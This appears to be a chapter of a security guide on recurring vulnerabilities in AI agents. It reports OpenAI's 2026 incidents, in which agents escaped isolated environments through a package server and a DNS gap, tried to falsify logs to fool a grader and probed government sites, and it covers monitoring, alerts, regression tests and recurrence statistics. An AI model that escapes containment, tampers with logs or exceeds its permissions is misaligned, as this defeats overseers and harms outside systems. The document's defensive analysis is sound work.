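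By September OpenAI had cut the detection delay from 11 days to 15 minutes. Response time had improved much less, from five and a half hours to two and a half. An automatic shutdown should have ended the September run, but it failed, and someone eventually stopped the run by hand.

### Was it the same flaw?

Before the July break-in, agents bypassed OpenAI's fix to its package server. After the server collapsed, OpenAI removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable paths and rebuilt the server, which was running again early on 6 July. Three attempts to reach the internet through it later that day failed. A regression test that repeated those attempts would have passed, but agents reached the internet again by another route less than 47 hours after the rebuild.

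Rebuilding the server had also deleted the agents' messages, but it had not changed what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained these agents while the old message exchange was running, and they soon found another way to leave notes.

The September agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. OpenAI had already removed the package server from its research environment, and the agent got out through a gap in DNS filtering. If the harm is defined as "an agent without internet access reaches the internet", the September incident looks like another bypass. It could also be a reintroduction, because the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the cause a configuration error, and somebody could have made that error after July. To settle this, OpenAI would have to publish the date the gap opened and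 say whether the July protections covered that training environment.

The September gap also resembles a flaw that was fixed in one system but left unpatched in another. OpenAI had patched a DNS leak in ChatGPT in February, and searching its other environments for the same weakness might have found the gap, though the two systems may have had nothing in common besides DNS.

Mediafax also reports that OpenAI's review found other cases of agents reaching outside services through DNS. The monitoring system had rated some of them less severe than it should have. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, this was sometimes taken as a sign that it had never got out of the isolated environment, even though its requests had.

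Most of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI commissioned an outside review from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, but Fortune (2026) notes that it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the slow response on 19 July, which matter most for monitoring.

### New rules, a failed shutdown and a pause

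OpenAI safeguards its more capable models by monitoring them, training them to behave well, and limiting what they can reach. Its August plan changed all three safeguards. The main monitoring method is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. Before July, OpenAI had used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI now requires it for all training and evaluation with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

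Under the plan, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone followed these rules. OpenAI also said in August that it was building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered, and that it eventually aimed to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

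The September incident was an early test of these rules. A reviewer received the alert 18 minutes after the agent got out, so under the August rule a severe alert should have led to a pause well within the first hour. Either the system graded this alert too low or people didn't follow the rule.

OpenAI announced a pause in training its latest models on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer. The pause also covered evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It added two independent blocks on the DNS route and limited lookups to a short list of domains.

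OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and explained why on 23 October. During the pause, teams of its own agents attacked the research environments and again escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This doesn't rule out routes that take some effort or set off an alert.

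One of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a widely used compression program. Its developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, without knowing it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. Users therefore kept running the flawed code for months after the fix, as Claude Code's customers did while the better command parser went unused.

On 22 October METR and Redwood published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

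### What an incident replay proves

After July, OpenAI ran records of the incident through the review system for Codex, its coding agent. This system has a second model check risky tool calls before they run, then blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI says the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested. It also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

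An incident replay of this kind shows that a monitor can recognise this particular activity in a record. That is useful, because a monitor that missed it even there would be worthless. It's much weaker evidence that the incident wouldn't have happened:

- OpenAI improved its chain-of-thought monitors using what it had learned from the investigation. A good result on the same incident is then close to a pass on a test whose answers the developers had seen.
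- The replay results come without a false-alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every tool call would also have caught the July agents.
- The record is fixed. Had the reviewer blocked one action, the agents would have tried something else, and the record can't show whether the reviewer would have caught that too.
- An alert doesn't stop anything by itself. People at OpenAI first saw agents reach the internet around 46 days before the break-in, which makes an alert one day ahead less reassuring than it sounds.

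The September incident was a better test of the improved monitoring because the developers hadn't seen it in advance. The system caught the main case quickly but underrated some related ones. Any team can run a similar check by replaying incidents it discovered after the monitor's last update, mixed with a large sample of ordinary sessions.

OpenAI also reran the July evaluation with the system prompt and agent harness that its customers use. It found that the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure "can drop" more than a hundredfold, wording that suggests a best case. The results are preliminary, but they are better evidence about prevention than a replay is, because the agents were free to act differently.

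### What to log

An investigator must be able to reconstruct a session without the agent's help. For the email assistant, the log should contain the model version, system prompt, tools and safeguards in use. It should also contain everything the assistant read and where it came from, each tool call and its result, changes to memory, and every decision by the agent harness to allow or block an action. A separate system should record network traffic, because a tool may do things that don't appear in its reply, as in the ETUDE attack.

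An agent shouldn't be able to alter the logs used to monitor it. In July, some agents tried to erase or falsify their own message logs to fool the automatic grader. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

Each session also needs its own credentials. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one login for the package server, which makes it harder to trace an entry in the server's log to a particular agent. The log should record failed attempts as well as successful ones, since the reviewers misjudged the DNS cases by looking at whether the agent succeeded.

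How long to keep logs depends on how long incidents take to detect. OpenAI found the Medicare access after 54 days, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have missed it. But an email assistant's logs are full of private mail, and keeping them longer creates another target for thieves. One compromise is to delete the message text early and keep the list of actions, recipients and addresses for a year.

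### Which actions should raise an alert

The most useful alerts are for actions that have no innocent explanation. If a session isn't supposed to have internet access, a single outside connection is enough to justify an alert. The same is true if an agent creates an administrator account, changes its own permissions, switches off its logging or uses a password that nobody gave it. OpenAI is adding tripwires that rely on deception. A simple example is a fake password left where no legitimate task would need it, so any attempt to use it is suspicious.

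Other actions are only unusual, such as a message to a new recipient or a very long session. They matter more when the task is difficult. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's hacking evaluation, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, security executive Zack Korman says that companies face a much higher risk when someone gives an agent a long, difficult task and walks away. Developers could set a lower alert threshold for such sessions, and for any session that follows repeated failures.

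The regression suite already counts blocked attempts separately from leaks, and monitoring should also use a different kind of alert for them. One blocked message to a stranger may not indicate a problem, but someone should investigate if the daily number triples after a model update.

### Why most alerts are false

A monitor with excellent error rates can still produce almost nothing but false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that one session in 100,000 contains an attack, and that the monitor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions there are 10 attacks, of which it detects 9.9 on average. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is

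9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) = 0.98%

or about one in a hundred. In general, if *b* is the share of sessions with an attack (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Even a monitor that caught every attack would raise the share of real attacks among alerts to only 0.99%. Reducing false alarms would help much more, since at a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, about half the alerts would be real.

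If a company handled a million such sessions a day and spent half an hour on each alert, reviewing the alerts would take 505 hours a day, or full eight-hour shifts for 63 people. Within a week, the reviewers would expect every alert to be false and start closing them unread.

A second check can filter out most of the false alerts before they reach a person. If it keeps 99% of the real alerts and clears 99% of the false ones, a person sees about 9.8 real alerts and 10 false ones each day. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two language models reading the same text may well misjudge the same cases, so it's better if the second check uses other evidence, such as the network log.

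The developers can also choose a response that does little harm when the alarm is false. Asking the user to confirm an email in 0.1% of sessions is a minor nuisance, but shutting down the whole service 1,000 times a day would be unacceptable. People should get the few alerts for actions that break an exact rule, plus any others that the second check doesn't dismiss.

The rarity of misconduct in ordinary use is no excuse for what happened in June, because misconduct is far more common than one session in 100,000 when a test gives powerful agents impossible hacking tasks. If it occurs in one session in 100, about 91% of the same monitor's alerts are correct. A team should therefore calculate this share separately for each kind of use, so that staff don't judge an alert from a dangerous experiment by their experience with harmless customer chats.

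### Rerunning known attacks on the live system

OpenAI warns in its technical report that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and that it's "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once". It plans to use automated probes to check regularly whether its controls still work.

For the email assistant, this means sending known attacks on a schedule to test accounts in the live service. The nightly regression tests may run against a copy whose settings no longer match the live ones. A few dozen attacks on the live service, each with a made-up secret, can reveal that somebody switched off a classifier or that a provider changed its model without notice.

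Each run should check whether the attack succeeded, whether an alert reached the right person, and how long it took to stop the session. Most teams would check only the attack. A drill before 20 September that included stopping the session could have exposed the broken automatic shutdown while nothing was at stake. Staff shouldn't always know in advance that an alert is a drill, or the measured response time will be unrealistically short.

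These runs need their own limits because the July break-in also began as a test. Outgoing mail should go to a dummy server, and the test accounts should hold no credentials that work anywhere else.

### From an incident to a regression test

Once an incident has been stopped, the first job is to save the logs and the exact configuration. Clean-up has to come next, because agents may leave things behind. On 19 July, agents running on a second model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage and used them to regain administrator access.

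The team then asks what failed, and writes a test for each failure. An incident usually has several, and the original attack is only one of them. For 20 September, the tests could look like this:

| What failed | Test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| The network filter had a gap | A short program inside the environment tries every available way to reach an outside server | Every attempt fails, with either of the two blocks switched off |
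| The monitor underrated some cases | Feed it the incident record, similar records and ordinary runs | It rates every escape as severe, even if the agent learned nothing, and few ordinary runs |
| Automatic shutdown didn't work | Start a harmless run that sets off a severe alert | The run ends within the time limit without human help |
| The agent looked for a way out | Give it tasks that it can't finish without internet access | It says that it can't finish, in nearly all runs |

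OpenAI says that each block is sufficient alone, so the first test switches off one at a time. With both on, the test would still pass after one had broken. This test should run after any change to the network settings, and the shutdown test should run after any change to the monitoring system. The last test measures a model's behaviour, so it needs many runs, in the scenario format that the regression suite already uses.

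As with any regression test, the team should first confirm that the new tests fail on the configuration from before the fix, which is a good reason to keep that configuration. Each test should also be labelled with the date of the incident, the date of the fix and the version it applies to, so the team can later work out how long its fixes last.

Any of these tests might have missed the unknown flaws that agents used on 8 July. But running the first test inside the rebuilt environment before evaluations resumed on 7 July would at least have been a search for other ways out. OpenAI did not make such a search until the September pause, when its agents found some.

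## Measuring recurrence over months

Teams commonly track vulnerabilities as tickets and close each ticket when the fix passes its test. A closed ticket shows only that the team believed the vulnerability was fixed on that day. Suppose two companies have each closed ten tickets and reopened none. One has rerun all ten tests every week, and the other has never rerun any. Their ticket lists look identical, but only the first company has evidence that its fixes lasted.

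### A record that follows each fix

To find out whether fixes last, a team needs one record per fix and has to keep adding to it. For the email assistant it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Private mail reaches an address that the user didn't choose |
| Root cause | The model follows instructions in the text of an email |
| Fix and its date | Classifier and new system prompt, with the version and the day it reached users |
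| Configuration tested | Versions of the model, system prompt, agent harness, tools, memory contents and safeguards |
| Test at the time of the fix | 200 planted emails, 4 successes |
| Every later result | Date, configuration, number of runs and number of successes, including passes |
| Recurrence | Its form, the earliest date the harm is known to have been possible again, and the date someone found it |
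| End of follow-up | Date and reason, such as the product's retirement |

The record has to include the configuration because a later result is hard to interpret without it. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of safeguards for language models, compares its results with a run from about six months earlier, but that run used different scoring and harness settings.

The date of the fix should come from testing the released version, because advisories can be wrong. The advisories for PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, imply that version 4.5.139 fixed a flaw in how it loads tools. Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, examined the released packages and found the protection only from 4.5.140 on. For a flaw in another framework, CrewAI, outside databases listed every release after 1.10.2rc1 as safe by inference, but Garware's test attack still worked against 1.11.0.

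### Three measures

- The recurrence rate is the share of fixes whose harm returns within a stated period, such as six months.
- Time to recurrence runs from the fix until the harm is possible again.
- Detection delay, for a fix, runs from that moment until someone finds out.

In OpenSSH, the time to recurrence was about fourteen years and the detection delay was about three. Both are unusually clear because a release removed the protection. When the recurrence is a bypass or an unpatched copy, the other route was often already open on the day of the fix, and when the fix was unproven, the harm never stopped. In these cases the time from fix to discovery mostly measures how hard people looked, so a team should report it separately from reintroduction times.

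The starting date matters too, as with ShadowLeak, where counting from OpenAI's notice of the fix gives only 23 days.

### Ten fixes followed for six months

Suppose a company follows ten fixes for six months. One fix fails in each of months 2, 3 and 5, and the harm returns. In month 4, the company retires two products whose fixes had held until then. The other five fixes still hold after six months.

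The simple recurrence rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. That is slightly too low, because it counts the two retired products as if their fixes had held for all six months. Statisticians call such cases right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before any recurrence. Leaving those two products out would give 3 out of 8, or 38%, which is too high because it ignores the months in which their fixes held.

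The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each fix for as long as anyone watched it. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) applies it to how long vulnerabilities last before a fix, and the same arithmetic works for how long a fix lasts. At each recurrence, the team divides the number of fixes that failed, *d*, by the number it was still following just beforehand, *n*. The estimated share still holding is the product of all the terms

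1 − *d*/*n*

up to that date.

| Month | Fixes still followed, *n* | Recurrences, *d* | Share that held this month | Estimated share still holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 0, then two retired | 8/8 | 80% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 67% |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 5/5 | 67% |

The estimated recurrence rate is therefore 33%. After month 4, one of the six fixes still being followed failed, so the method assumes that the fixes in the two retired products would each have had the same one-in-six chance of failing. That adds a third of a case to the three real ones, and 3.33 out of 10 is 33%.

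This assumes that the retirements were unrelated to security. If the company retired those products because their protections kept breaking, both fixes might have failed by month 6, which would make the true figure 50%.

The average time to recurrence among the three failures is 3.3 months, but this is not the average time a fix lasts because it excludes fixes that were still working when the study ended. Even the median is unknown, since fewer than half of the fixes have failed.

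Ten cases also leave the 33% very uncertain. The usual formula for the standard error, Greenwood's, multiplies the share still holding by the square root of the sum of *d*/(*n*(*n* − *d*)):

0.667 × √(1/90 + 1/72 + 1/30) = 0.16

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives a recurrence rate anywhere from 2% to 65%. A version that is more reliable in small samples gives 12% to 73%. The correction from 30% to 33% is trivial by comparison, although it grows when a company retires many products.

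The company would have to follow about 85 fixes for the full six months to know its recurrence rate to within 10 percentage points. It would need roughly 80 fixes before an improvement and 80 after to show that it had halved the rate from 33% to 17%. These estimates are optimistic because they are calculated as if the fixes were independent, but one model upgrade could undo several on the same day. Most companies won't have enough cases to calculate a precise rate, but they can still use the record to see which fixes failed and how.

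### Weekly and quarterly tests

A test that fails today shows only that the harm returned at some point since the test last passed. That period is at most seven days with weekly tests and about 91 days with quarterly tests.

If the company in the example had tested only at the end of months 3 and 6, it would have recorded the first two recurrences in month 3 and the last in month 6. The final estimate would still be 33% (8/10 × 5/6 leaves 67% of fixes holding), but the company would have lost most of the information about timing. Quarterly tests can also miss a recurrence. If one release removes a protection and another happens to restore it four weeks later, a quarterly test has only a 31% chance of falling in between.

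Weekly testing doesn't have to take more runs than quarterly testing. If the team runs the email assistant's 30-run test every week, it uses 390 runs a quarter and would find a return to a 20% attack success rate after about four days on average. If it did the same 390 runs in one quarterly batch, it would find the return after an average of six and a half weeks. The team can still combine the weekly results to look for a smaller rise.

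Frequent testing can add false recurrences to the record, though. The 30-run test raises a false alarm 2.2% of the time. Ten fixes tested weekly for six months produce 260 results, so even if every fix held, five or six tests would fail by chance, more than the three real recurrences in the example. A team should therefore run a second full batch before recording a recurrence, which cuts the expected number of false entries to about 0.1.

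### When a bypass counts as a new bug

What counts as a recurrence can change the rate more than any statistical correction. Suppose the recurrence in month 2 was a reintroduction and the other two were bypasses. A company that files each bypass as a new bug would report one recurrence in ten fixes, or 10%. Once it fixes the two "new" bugs, they count as successful fixes, and the simple rate drops to one in twelve, or 8%. Bounties that pay for each separate bug encourage this way of counting.

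PraisonAI shows how this happens in public records. Its first fix guarded the reported route for loading untrusted tool code but left a second route open. Garware tested both routes on version 4.6.31 and found that the original attack failed but the second still worked. PraisonAI closed the second route in 4.6.32. The two flaws have separate CVE numbers, so anyone counting CVEs would find two vulnerabilities and two fixes. The second advisory's title does describe the flaw as a patch bypass, but a reader has to notice that wording.

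The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) favour separate numbers, instructing the organisations that assign them to consider whether flaws can be fixed independently. This suits administrators, who need to know which patches they lack. Under the same rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique generally isn't a vulnerability. A reworded email that slips past the assistant's classifier might therefore never get a CVE number, even if it leaks the same mail as before.

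Changes to the rules for assigning CVE numbers can affect how often vulnerabilities appear to recur. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) studied CVE records that list several patches. They found no CVE issued after 2020 in which the first patch had introduced a new vulnerability, and they note that this shift coincided with a stronger emphasis on assigning new numbers. The shift probably doesn't mean that developers stopped making that mistake.

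Counting recurrences by harm can make every fix look like a failure if the harm is defined too broadly. The later DNS leak in ChatGPT counts as a recurrence of ShadowLeak if the recorded harm is "private data leaves ChatGPT", but not if it is "private data leaves in a web address". Teams should write down the harm before follow-up begins and publish a separate rate for each form of recurrence, so that readers can recombine the rates.

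### What current guidance asks for

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes the Agentic AI Lens, a set of recommended practices for companies that build agents. One of these practices, *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming*, warns that untested controls "degrade quietly". It recommends that teams scan agents automatically at each deployment and on a schedule, track findings until someone fixes them, and keep a versioned history of scenarios, results and repairs. It also recommends comparing detection times across rounds of testing.

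A team that did all this would have most of the data it needs to calculate a recurrence rate. But AWS doesn't ask teams to calculate one. It has them track a finding only until it's repaired, and its practice doesn't include linking a later failure to the earlier fix.

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief is less specific. It says safeguards will need continuous reassessment and lists comprehensive evaluation suites as a research need, but doesn't mention what should happen to a finding after it is fixed. For the infrastructure around an agent, it refers readers to general standards from NIST, the US standards agency, but says NIST's Cybersecurity Framework wasn't designed for the capabilities of current agents. Neither AWS nor the Forum calls for tracking recurrence.

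### Twenty-four MCP vulnerabilities

Public datasets would help if they pooled enough fixes from different companies. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) published what they call the first curated dataset of vulnerabilities in MCP software. They began with 119 CVE records that mentioned "MCP" and removed duplicates, incomplete entries and the many records where it meant something else, such as a part of a chip. That left 24 vulnerabilities disclosed by February 2026, 21 of them rated critical or high.

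For each of the 24 flaws, the dataset gives the type and whether it affected a server, a client or a development kit. Three yes-or-no labels describe the cause: poor input checking, poor access control, or a gap in the protocol itself. These fields help testers decide what to test first. For example, 18 of the flaws involved poor input checking.

The dataset can't be used to calculate a recurrence rate or a time to recurrence, because it has no later test results and no field that links one flaw to another. The sources also give only the year of disclosure for 20 of the 24 records. He, Patel and Wang say they didn't check whether the patches fully worked or caused regressions. For one flaw, they list version 1.25.1 of a development kit as both the last vulnerable version and the version with the fix.

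The dataset lists two flaws in Orval, a code generator, but has no field for recording whether or how they are related. Both affected client software and came from unchecked input. Version 7.18.0 fixed one, but developers need 8.0.2 to be safe from both. The second flaw could be an unpatched copy of the first, a bypass of its fix or an unrelated mistake. The dataset's maintainers may later add affected versions and links to patches, which would let someone investigate such pairs.

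### Studies of how long fixes last

No published study appears to follow a set of fixes to AI agents over months and retest them. The closest is Garware's pilot, which compares versions of four frameworks at six points where they enforce a security rule. Garware looked for a second route only in PraisonAI, chose the cases by hand and makes no claim about how common such failures are. Longer studies could usefully copy the pilot's rule that a pass counts only if a permitted action also works in the same run. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, so a broken test isn't mistaken for a lasting fix.

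Two laboratory studies are less relevant than they sound. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing software, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This suggests that a first repair can be very weak against an attacker who reads it, but the rounds came from continuing sessions, so they aren't a sample of independent fixes. *PRECEPT* (2026) reports a "recurrence rate", but for how often coding agents repeat a type of mistake in the code they write. They repeated it in 26.7% of later tasks after fixing an example and in 27.5% without having fixed one.

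Ordinary software has better data, yet the answers still depend on how researchers collect the cases. Qi and colleagues found incomplete fixes in 641 of 25,113 CVE records with open-source patches, or 2.6%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, cite an earlier estimate of 12%. The two studies disagree even more about timing:

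| | Qi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 518 incomplete fixes with known dates | 26 incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel |
| How they found them | Several patches listed in one CVE record | Descriptions containing "incomplete" or "incorrect" |
| Typical time to the correction | Less than a day in 65% of cases | 50 to 200 days |
| Slow cases | 7% took more than 30 days | One took over four years |

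A developer who corrects a patch the same afternoon will probably list both patches in one record. A correction that comes months later is more likely to get its own CVE number and drop out of the first count. The longer times are therefore probably a better guide to fixes that people believed were finished, though 26 cases from one project is a small sample.

A similar study of agents could start from *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which provides 116 flaws in software built on language models, each with runnable security tests in several variants and tests of normal function. Researchers could run these tests against every later release of the same software and publish both passes and failures. Because the tests replay fixed attack text in place of the model's answers, they would find flaws reintroduced in program code and some bypasses, but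 would not detect whether a model had become easier to deceive.
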